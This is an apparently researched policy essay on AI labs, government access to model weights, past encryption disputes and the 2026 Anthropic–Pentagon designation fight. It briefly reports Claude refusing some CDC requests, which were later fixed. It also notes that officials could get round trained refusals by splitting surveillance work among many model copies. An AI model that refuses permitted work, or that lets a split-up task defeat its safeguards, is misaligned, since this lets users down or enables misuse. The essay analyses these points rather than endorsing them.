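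The NSA's latest plan partly separates them again by creating different centres for cybersecurity, AI and global intelligence. The hackers are expected to join the global intelligence centre. Matishak found that the future of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which houses the AI Security Center, was unclear. If the AI Security Center moved into the new AI centre, the people protecting labs could work beside the people trying to get more use out of the labs' models. Even if it joined the cybersecurity centre, both groups would report to the same director.

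Google's experience is a reason for caution. In 2010 the Washington Post reported that Google was arranging for the NSA to help it investigate an attack from China. In 2013 the Post reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA and GCHQ had secretly tapped the links between Google's data centres abroad. This suggests that working with the NSA on defence did not stop the agency from spying on Google's network, though no public evidence shows that the defensive work helped with the tapping.

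Britain keeps the two missions in separate organisations within GCHQ. In 2018 GCHQ published its rules for handling newly discovered software flaws. Its default is to disclose them, and the head of the NCSC chairs the committee that oversees the process, but GCHQ can still keep a flaw secret for intelligence work. The rules cover only software flaws, not what GCHQ may do with a lab's staff list or network plans.

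### How labs have used government help

OpenAI did not report a 2023 breach to the FBI. A hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology, but did not reach the systems where it builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its employees and board in April 2023. According to a New York Times report summarised in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024), executives kept the breach from the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners.

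Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's executives didn't think the hacker was connected to a foreign government. They may have been right, but they didn't ask the agencies best placed to check. The breach prompted Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a member of OpenAI's technical staff, to warn the board that the company was doing too little to keep foreign spies out.

Google called the FBI about Ding. He had uploaded more than 500 confidential files over about a year, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. Google learned of some of the uploads in December 2023, and an internal investigator questioned him. He then booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. After Google's call, the FBI got warrants to search his home and cloud account, which Google's own investigators could not have done.

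OpenAI also turned to the FBI when it found the recording device in September 2026. The company said it had used its own models to identify the engineer, according to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*. The FBI alleges in its complaint that OpenAI then put a camera in the conference room, which filmed him checking behind the television where the device had been, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). The engineer is now out on bond, and his lawyer says that he looks forward to defending the case, according to Combs (2026), *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*.

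According to public accounts of the Google and OpenAI cases, each company discovered the problem itself before the FBI began its work. The accounts include no advance warning from an intelligence agency, although one could have been kept secret. Both companies relied on the government mainly for police powers.

Even this kind of help can expose a lab's secrets to its own government. According to the Department of Justice, meetings in the bugged room often covered confidential matters, including OpenAI's dealings with governments. The device's recordings were encrypted, but if investigators decrypted them, the FBI might hear OpenAI's executives discussing how to negotiate with the US government. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

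The government depends on the labs too. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that in December 2026 the NSA told agencies with national security systems to strengthen their defences because AI companies had discovered weaknesses in encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI were among the companies that publicly supported the effort. An intelligence agency could also use such weaknesses to read other people's messages. Because the NSA benefits from early access to these discoveries, it has a reason to stay on good terms with the labs that make them.

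### Does dependence explain why plans omit friendly governments?

Labs' fear of offending an agency that supplies warnings may partly explain why their published security plans omit friendly governments, but the evidence for this is weak.

Anthropic's 2025 standard already treated friendly and hostile states alike, a year before NSPM-11 offered the new partnerships, so those partnerships probably don't explain that choice. The Biden memorandum had promised warnings by then, so Anthropic may have had something to lose, but the company gave a different reason for leaving out state attackers. In 2023, OpenAI decided not to report a serious breach to the FBI, which suggests that it did not feel dependent enough on the bureau to have to.

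Fear of offending the government also makes a poor explanation for Anthropic's later behaviour. The company has fought the Pentagon in court over limits on military use, and its July 2026 policy still names no country as a possible attacker, not even China, though no American agency would have objected to naming China. Anthropic might still have avoided the subject to keep the dispute from spreading to agencies whose help it values.

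Dependence may affect the terms labs accept more than the wording of their threat models. A lab that needs the NSA's vetting could still insist that the agency use the files only for vetting, delete them when an employee leaves, and keep them from the agency's recruiters. Publishing such terms would be better evidence of a lab's independence than a sentence in its threat model naming the NSA as a possible thief.

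## Have technology companies managed to refuse their own governments before?

Technology companies have delayed government demands, narrowed them and sometimes outlasted them, but they have rarely won a lasting right to refuse. The five best-known disputes concern customers' data or the encryption that protects it. No court in those disputes considered whether a government could order a company to hand over something like model weights.

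All five are cases of contested access. Some of them took place in secret, but only the public was in the dark.

### Yahoo and Lavabit fought in secret

In 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, which let the US government order companies to help monitor people believed to be outside the country, without a separate warrant for each person. Yahoo refused to comply with such orders because it considered them unconstitutional. The government took the company to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works almost entirely in secret.

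Yahoo lost in court in April 2008. It asked to delay complying while it appealed, but the court refused. The next month the government threatened a fine of $250,000 a day that would double every week, according to ITPro's *Yahoo reveals fine threats of up to $250,000 by US government*. At that rate, ten weeks of refusal would have cost about $1.8 billion. Yahoo began to comply, and in August a higher secret court ruled against it.

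That court published a version of its ruling in January 2009 without Yahoo's name. The government released many more of the documents in 2014, according to ODNI (2014), the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. Common Dreams' *How US Govt Bullied Yahoo! over NSA Access to User Data* (2014) reports that Yahoo's general counsel complained that parts of the file were still secret from his own team.

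Yahoo's defeat also made it harder for other companies to refuse. ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine* reports that the government got the court's permission to show other companies documents from the case, and used these to persuade them to hand over customer data. Yahoo could not openly warn these companies or ask for their support. Google, AOL and Skype were among the companies that supplied data to PRISM, the NSA programme at issue, according to The Intercept (2014).

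Lavabit was a much smaller company, an encrypted email service run by its owner, Ladar Levison. In 2013 federal investigators wanted information about one of its users. The user was almost certainly Edward Snowden, whose email address the government later left in a released court file by mistake. The investigators first obtained orders under the Pen/Trap Statute, which covers records of who contacts whom, and the Stored Communications Act, which covers data that a provider stores.

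Because Lavabit encrypted its traffic, the investigators' device could not pick out one user's data. Investigators then used a subpoena and a search warrant to demand the private keys that protected all of Lavabit's users. A court brief on the website of the ACLU of Virginia (2017) argued that this exposed the 400,000 other users. Levison offered to collect the target's data himself for a fee, but the government refused.

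A court order barred Levison from telling his customers any of this. When he missed the deadline for the keys, the court began fining him $5,000 a day. Two days later, on 7 August 2013, he gave the government a disk containing the keys and shut Lavabit down, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Lavabit*. He lost his business, but with the service closed, nobody could use the keys to read new emails.

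Levison also lost his appeal, *In re UNDER SEAL*. Judge Agee, writing for a unanimous panel, upheld the penalties. In the lower court, Levison had objected to giving up the keys in only one sentence, which was too little to preserve his main argument. The appeal court therefore never decided whether the government can force a company to hand over its master keys, as Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Upholds Contempt Against Lavabit* pointed out.

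### Apple and Microsoft fought in public

The FBI's 2016 dispute with Apple raised a similar question, and a legal casebook page, H2O's *United States v. Lavabit, LLC*, presents the two cases together. In both, the FBI went to court to make a company get around its own encryption.

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered one attacker's work iPhone but did not have the passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. Apple had already given the FBI the iCloud backups it held but could not read the data on the phone itself.

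On 16 February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would switch off the phone's erase function and let the FBI guess the passcode by computer. She relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other powers. Apple could speak freely because the government had made its request in open court. Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, published a letter to customers, and the company asked the judge to withdraw the order. Apple estimated that the software would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It also argued that once the software existed, governments would demand it for other phones.

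The judge never ruled on Apple's objections, because the FBI paid an outside party to break into the phone and dropped the case in late March. A judge in New York had recently rejected a similar request about another iPhone, but his decision did not bind other courts.

In a filing that March, government lawyers noted that the FBI could modify the phone's software itself if it had Apple's source code and the private key Apple uses to approve software. They said they had not demanded these because they thought Apple would like that even less, and they cited the Lavabit ruling. The government could now answer the complaint that the work was too burdensome by demanding the code and key and having officials do the work.

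In December 2013 a federal judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug investigation. Microsoft stored the emails in Dublin. Its American staff could have retrieved them, but the company argued that the Stored Communications Act did not authorise warrants for data held abroad. It also campaigned publicly against the warrant, and other technology firms and the Irish government filed briefs in the case.

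Microsoft lost twice, then agreed to be held in contempt so that it could appeal, and won in July 2016. The government took the case to the Supreme Court, but Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, before the justices ruled. The law requires communications and cloud companies to produce customer data they control, wherever they store it. Microsoft supported the law, which also gave companies a limited way to object when an order conflicted with certain foreign laws. Investigators got a new warrant, and the Supreme Court ended the case because the parties had nothing left to dispute. Microsoft had kept the emails from the government for more than four years.

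### A British order that leaked

Apple is in a dispute with the United Kingdom, an allied state where it does a great deal of business. In January 2025 the home secretary gave Apple a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. *The Ticker Tape* (Keenan and Basri, 2026) explains that such a notice requires a company to keep the ability to help with later warrants, which can include removing encryption that the company applied, but that the notice does not itself authorise surveillance.

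The British government targeted Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the encryption keys for iCloud backups on customers' own devices. Apple does not have the keys, so it cannot read these backups even in response to a lawful request, according to The Record. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports that a court filing indicated the order covered iCloud customers anywhere in the world.

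The law bans companies from revealing that they have received a notice. The order became public only because somebody told the Washington Post, which reported it on 7 February 2025. Later that month Apple stopped offering the setting to new British users. EFF (2025), a digital rights group, said Apple chose to remove the feature instead of building a back door. Apple kept its promise never to build one, but it now holds the keys to these customers' backups and can answer valid legal requests for them, as IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order* explains. Britain therefore gained much of the access it wanted to British users' data, while Apple protected customers elsewhere.

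Apple also challenged the order in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that handles complaints about surveillance. The Home Office wanted to keep even the existence of the hearing secret. In *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, Singh and Johnson (2025) called this "a truly extraordinary step", refused the request, and made public that Apple was the claimant.

American politicians helped Apple in the meantime. President Trump compared the British demand to something you hear about in China. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the order, which would have covered Americans' data. The Financial Times reported that Britain issued a new order in September that was limited to British users. British officials told the newspaper that Washington was no longer pressing them to withdraw it. Apple's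 first claim ended because of what the tribunal called a change of circumstances, and the company filed a second in July 2026.

By then many people had discussed the order publicly, but the British government still refused to confirm that it existed. Its lawyer argued that confirming it would help "hostile actors", according to The Jerusalem Post's *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal rejected this argument and confirmed that Apple had received a notice. Keenan and Basri say that no court or tribunal had previously confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes.

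The ruling does not settle whether the notice is lawful. The notice's contents are still secret, and the parties are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027, according to the judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026). The judges also quoted a letter in which two members of the US Congress wrote that Britain let Apple brief the vice president, the attorney general and their staff, but barred it from discussing the matter further with Congress.

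### What separated the cases

| Case | What the government wanted | Could the company comply? | Could it speak publicly? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo, 2007–08 | Continuing access to data on foreign targets | Yes, it held the data | No | Yahoo lost and complied |
| Lavabit, 2013 | One user's data, then the keys protecting all users | Yes, it held the keys | Not while the fight lasted | Lavabit gave up the keys and closed |
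| Apple and the FBI, 2016 | Software to help open one phone | Only by writing new software | Yes | The FBI got in another way and withdrew |
| Microsoft, 2013–18 | One customer's emails in Ireland | Yes, from the United States | Yes | Microsoft won on appeal, then Congress changed the law |
| Apple and Britain, 2025 onwards | A lasting ability to read encrypted backups | Only by weakening or removing the encryption | Not without permission | Apple withdrew the feature in Britain, and its challenge continues |

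A request for one person's data can become a demand for the means to access many people's. In Lavabit's case, the government was investigating a single suspect but eventually demanded the encryption keys that protected all of the company's users. The FBI asked Apple for software to help unlock one phone, but Apple feared that it would have to provide the same help repeatedly. Microsoft's case was narrower, because it could have copied one customer's emails without exposing anybody else's.

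An order for model weights would always be a demand for a general capability, because a government with the weights can use the model on any subject. A lab can separate one customer's conversations from another's, but it can't hand over only the part of a model that answers questions about a particular suspect.

The companies' technical ability to comply does not alone explain the results. Microsoft could easily have retrieved the emails, yet it held out longer than the others. Apple could have written the FBI's software within a month. Apple's design helped because the FBI needed the company to help carry out the order, and Apple could describe that help as building a weapon against its own customers.

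The companies that could speak publicly did better. Apple and Microsoft could explain their positions and recruit allies early on, while Yahoo had to argue in secret. Civil liberties groups backed Lavabit on appeal, but by then it had given up its keys. In the British case, Apple couldn't announce the order, but the leak led the American government to get involved. This suggests that publicity helped, though five cases are too few to show that it caused the results. Yahoo also faced a court used to hearing only from the government, and Lavabit was a tiny company that made a serious legal mistake.

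### Why weights are harder to withhold than encryption keys

Apple's best defence against the British order was that it didn't have the encryption keys. AI labs could copy this design for some kinds of data. A lab that never stored customers' conversations, or deleted them quickly, would have little to hand over if the government demanded them. Yahoo's and Microsoft's cases are fairly close precedents for conversations that a lab does store.

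A lab has no similar way to avoid holding its model's weights. The weights must be loaded onto chips for the model to answer requests, and a lab that hosts its own model either controls those chips or rents them from a company that does. Researchers also need the weights to train the next version. The lab can encrypt its stored copies and restrict who can use them, but it cannot truthfully tell a court that it has no access to its own model.

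A lab could come closer to Apple's 2016 position by running its models on hardware designed so that no employee can export the weights without rebuilding the system. An order for a copy would then require engineers to build a way to export them, and the lab could argue that this was an unreasonable burden. The argument would be weaker than Apple's, because a lab with several data centres already needs some way to move its models between them. Officials could also demand the encryption keys and do the work themselves, as government lawyers suggested in Apple's case.

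Lavabit's keys are the closest parallel to model weights, because in both cases a single secret gives access to everything. But Levison could make his keys useless for new emails by closing the service, whereas a copied model would keep working on government computers even if the lab shut down. A lab could delete its weights before handing them over, but that would destroy its main product, and doing so after an order arrived might be a crime.

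Timing would also matter more for a lab than for Yahoo, which had to comply before its appeal was decided. If Yahoo had won, the government would at least have had to stop collecting new data. A lab that won its appeal after handing over a model could not be sure that every copy had been deleted.

Labs may have stronger legal grounds for refusing than these facts suggest. The Stored Communications Act and the CLOUD Act cover customers' communications and records, not model weights. The Protect America Act covered surveillance of people abroad, so an American agency seeking a copy of a lab's weights would probably need another legal basis, which the lab could challenge. The All Writs Act is broader, but no higher court decided whether it could be used to force Apple to write software.

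Apple's arguments would help most if the government ordered a lab to change its model, for example by retraining it to stop refusing military requests. Such an order, like the FBI's, would make a company's engineers build something they objected to. But a government that already had a copy of the weights could hire its own engineers to retrain the model, so a lab that gave up a copy could lose its chance to object to later changes.

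### Can publicity and litigation make up for this?

Microsoft's case is the best argument that labs could still refuse. Microsoft had the emails and could retrieve them, but it used lawyers and a public campaign to delay the government for more than four years. Apple was also technically able to comply in 2016. A lab that holds its weights could use the same methods, and Anthropic has already gone to court in its public dispute with the Pentagon.

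Delay may help a lab more than it helped Microsoft, because a leading AI model can fall behind its rivals within months, while old emails can remain useful evidence for years. A lab that kept the government waiting for four years might hand over an obsolete model. Delay would help only if the court suspended the order during the case and the order did not also cover the lab's newer models.

Publicity can also make a government look for an alternative. The FBI stopped needing Apple once an outside party had opened the phone. An agency that wanted a powerful model might similarly turn to a rival lab willing to provide one. The lab that refused would have protected its own weights, but the agency would still gain a similar capability. If no rival had a comparable model, the agency would have a stronger reason to keep fighting the refusal.

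These advantages depend heavily on whether the government lets the company speak. The Justice Department chose to make its San Bernardino request in open court, where a terrorist attack gave it a sympathetic case, but it often prefers secrecy. In 2016 Microsoft complained that courts had issued nearly 2,600 secrecy orders against it in 18 months, more than two-thirds of them with no end date. An intelligence agency seeking a model for classified work would also have an obvious reason to ask for secrecy.

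A leak could make the dispute public, as it did in Britain, but a lab can't count on one. Help from another government is less likely when the demand comes from the lab's home state. The US government defended an American company against Britain while a British order threatened Americans' data, but reportedly stopped pressing once the order covered only people in Britain. An American lab fighting its own government would have no equally powerful government to turn to, and it couldn't solve the problem by withdrawing a product from one foreign market.

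Even public victories may last only until the legislature acts. Less than two years after Microsoft won its appeal, Congress changed the law the company had relied on. It could similarly pass a law requiring labs to hand over model weights, although a lab could still challenge it on constitutional grounds. To pass such a law, officials would at least have to say publicly what access they wanted and why, and labs could argue for limits before the vote.

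## What happens when an AI lab refuses its own government?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused a demand from the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The lawsuits that followed made this the best-documented case of an AI lab resisting its own government. The Pentagon already had lawful access to Anthropic's Claude models, and the dispute was over what it could do with them.

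### Two limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through Anthropic's partner companies. The usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

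These bans were only contractual, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. Once it had supplied a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it could not read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic could not see the scores.

For a long time this arrangement suited both sides. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. That autumn, officials told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put a clause allowing such use in every contract for AI services.

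Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons alone. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he was right, a promise to obey the law would not have ruled out the surveillance that worried him.

### The deadline and the designation

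Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was threatening to exclude Anthropic as too dangerous to buy from, while also implying that the department could not do without it.

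Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and similar users to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military.

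Agencies began to comply the same day. Over the following week, the Treasury removed Claude from its systems, and the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the designation. The company estimated that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

Private talks nevertheless continued. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote a memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable national security threat. Two days later, the day Anthropic received its formal designation letter, he emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on contract wording.

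The government also kept using Anthropic's models. The Pentagon used them to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In April, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to deploy Anthropic's new Mythos model, according to news reports cited by Lin. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because it could find and repair software flaws. The NSA's reported use makes it harder to believe that officials thought Anthropic would sabotage its own models, although an agency might accept some risk for an unusually useful tool.

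### OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon

A few hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. He claimed it contained the same two restrictions that officials had just refused to accept from Anthropic.

Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* concluded that the wording OpenAI released did not meaningfully restrict the government. The surveillance clause banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but tied that ban to existing laws and rules. Those laws were already in force when the NSA collected the phone records of millions of Americans, as Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. An OpenAI official said that the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyse commercial data at scale, but the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' phone location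 data without a warrant and considered this legal.

To supplement its contract, OpenAI said it would train its models to refuse problematic requests and place engineers with security clearances alongside the military. Those engineers might notice misuse that Anthropic, which could not see the Pentagon's prompts, would have missed. Trained refusals offer less protection against a large surveillance programme, because officials could split the work among many copies of the model, and each copy might have too little context to recognise the programme.

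In July OpenAI published a firmer description of its contracts, saying they allow no use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or for directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Pentagon's obligations still depend on the contract wording, not on OpenAI's summary of it.

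The deal also weakened Anthropic's bargaining position, because the Pentagon now had another supplier of frontier models. By September the department was close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Employees of Google and of OpenAI itself filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

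### Why two courts reached different results

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts. Lin heard the California case, which challenged the designation under Section 3252 of the military procurement code and the announcements by Trump and Hegseth. On 26 March she temporarily blocked all three measures but left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier.

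The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which sends challenges to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April its judges refused to suspend the designation. They thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported, but they did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active military conflict.

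The final rulings also had opposite outcomes. The table's details of the appeals ruling come from Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the judges | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
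| The Pentagon's failure to follow required procedures | Harmful to Anthropic | Harmless |
| Result | Designation unlawful, permanently blocked | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin found little support for the Pentagon's security argument. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter it during a war. The government later backed away from this claim because Anthropic had no access to deployed models. Its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that the government could not trust Anthropic. The evidence for this distrust was mostly the company's public statements, so Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against speech that the First Amendment protects.

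The D.C. Circuit majority read FASCSA as covering a supplier that limits what a product can do, whatever its motives, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Judge Henderson dissented because she thought the law required malicious intent. The majority also gave weight to the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory update it, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. That reasoning fits poorly with the evidence in California, where Anthropic showed that an update means supplying a whole new model, which the Pentagon tests before using.

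If the ruling stands, it reaches well beyond Anthropic. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the government could use FASCSA against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A lab would then risk exclusion from defence work for insisting on limits its military customer disliked.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reported that former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who supported the request. The government opposed the request on 18 November.

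Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. For now, the FASCSA designation remains in force and the Section 3252 designation remains blocked. Michael said on 20 November that Anthropic's products were "definitely" still a supply-chain risk.

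### The government's reasons

The administration's main argument is that elected leaders should decide how the military fights. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes a chain of command running from the American people through their president to the soldier. Nobody elected Amodei, so a general who follows his company's rules is taking direction from someone voters cannot remove. Anthropic accepted part of this argument. In his public refusal, Amodei said that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

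Officials also worried that no commander could safely depend on a phone call to a company in the middle of an attack. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. He added that the limits made Claude useless to weapons developers, who are an essential part of the military's supply chain.

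The government's examples of actual problems are weaker. Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive reportedly questioned Claude's use in a military operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

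These arguments give the Pentagon good reason to buy from someone else. Anthropic never denied that it could, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The arguments give much less support to Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic, which Lin found he had no power to issue under Section 3252.

The phrase "all lawful uses" also assumes that the law settles what the government may do, but government lawyers often interpret surveillance law in secret. After the Snowden leaks, officials defended the bulk collection of phone records by arguing that every American's records were relevant to terrorism investigations. A lab could accept that elected leaders should command the army and still not want to rely on their lawyers' reading of the law.

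### The June restriction on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The June 2026 export-control dispute concerned foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest models. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. Labs employ many foreign researchers, so limiting foreign nationals' access can disrupt the labs' own work as well as their sales.

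Parts of the NSA lost access too (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The prospect of losing access gives officials a reason to be careful with export controls on a supplier they use, but it did not stop them from imposing these limits.

### What NSPM-11 requires of suppliers

Trump signed NSPM-11 while the lawsuits were under way. Section 2(c) prohibits any outside "commercial entity or adversary" from controlling the AI systems that agencies depend on. The rule groups American suppliers with foreign enemies and is concerned with what each is able to do, regardless of intent.

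Anthropic's arrangement for Claude Gov already nearly met these technical conditions, since the company could not alter a deployed model or switch it off. A hosted model may not meet them, so section 2(c) gives agencies another reason to ask for copies that run on machines they control.

Section 3(b) makes loss of contracts the penalty for a repeated "pattern of conduct" that conflicts with the memo's policies. Agencies can terminate a contract for convenience, which requires no fault by the supplier, or for default, which means the supplier is held at fault and can be liable for extra costs. The rule also covers subcontractors, so a lab could not avoid it by selling through a partner. Agency heads who grant a temporary exception must report it in writing to two of the president's senior advisers within 30 days.

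*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), by lawyers at Crowell & Moring, reads section 3(b) as an order to end contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. This reading goes further than the text, which does not mention usage limits. Agencies could still argue that a lab that can enforce a usage ban in court has the power to "prevent use". The memo does not define how many refusals make a pattern.

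Section 2(d) of the White House memo also commits national security agencies not to use AI for unlawful surveillance. This does not replace the promise Anthropic wanted, because it does not rule out lawful surveillance. Section 7 also provides that the memo creates no enforceable rights against the government, so a lab could not sue over a broken commitment as it could over a broken contract term.

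### The government's levers

Losing the Pentagon as a customer was probably the smallest threat to Anthropic. The agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, while the company raised about $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market in November, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. The designation threatened far more revenue because it affected Anthropic's other customers, including companies that also sell to the military. Export controls can go further because they can interrupt the service itself. Anthropic survived the lost contract and the designation, with some help from a court order, but a smaller lab might not have lasted until a judge ruled.

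Publicity helped both sides. Trump's post made agencies drop Claude before officials had written a formal risk assessment, and it frightened private customers. Anthropic's public statements won it allies and became the basis of its successful free-speech claim, but on Lin's reading they also provoked the punishment. She thought the evidence plausibly showed that the government would have made a quiet deal with Anthropic after punishing it publicly.

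Labs with federal contracts may now find it harder to speak out. On 20 November Trump ordered contractors to tell the White House immediately about congressional requests concerning their work with the executive branch. They must also withhold communications that officials consider privileged, Crowell & Moring reported. A lab in a dispute with the Pentagon could struggle to show Congress the relevant emails.

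All this pressure concerned the terms on which the government used Claude. Anthropic did not refuse to supply a model, and nobody in the case accused officials of stealing weights or planning to. The dispute is good evidence that a home government may punish a lab for refusing, but weak evidence about whether an agency would break into one.

The government never carried out its strongest threat, which was to invoke the Defense Production Act. This Korean War-era law lets the president make companies put defence orders first. Apple's fight with the FBI left open how far a government can make a company build or supply something it objects to, and using the Act to remove Anthropic's limits would have raised that question again. Search warrants and subpoenas can force a lab to produce evidence, but they are a poor basis for taking a model for general military use.

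The US government would probably need clear authority from Congress to seize a lab or its weights outright. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills without such authority, even though he argued that a strike would endanger troops in Korea.

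## Why do some argue that home-government access is an advantage?

Supporters of home-government access make four main claims. They argue that the state needs the best AI models for defence and intelligence, and that voters can hold an elected government to account but not a private company. They also argue that rival states can already use their own labs' models, and that labs cannot keep out the strongest spies without state help. All four claims concern lawful access, although some supporters would also let the government override a lab that objected.

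### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had warned OpenAI's board about its security after the 2023 breach, made all four claims in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he also launched an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. This gives him a financial interest in his forecast that AGI is close.

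In "The Project," chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The government's relationship with the labs might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, with labs and cloud companies joining a venture that works as a national security project. He does not expect the military to employ every researcher, but a few hundred would move to a secure site. He puts quotation marks around "voluntarily" when describing the labs' agreement to merge, which suggests he thinks they would have little choice.

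He calls his main claim descriptive, because he thinks a government project is inevitable whether or not it turns out well. But he also calls such a project the only sane option, so he is recommending it too.

The US government has so far bought from the AI labs without merging them. DW reported that in May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies to put their AI systems on its classified networks. The companies included OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which still compete with each other.

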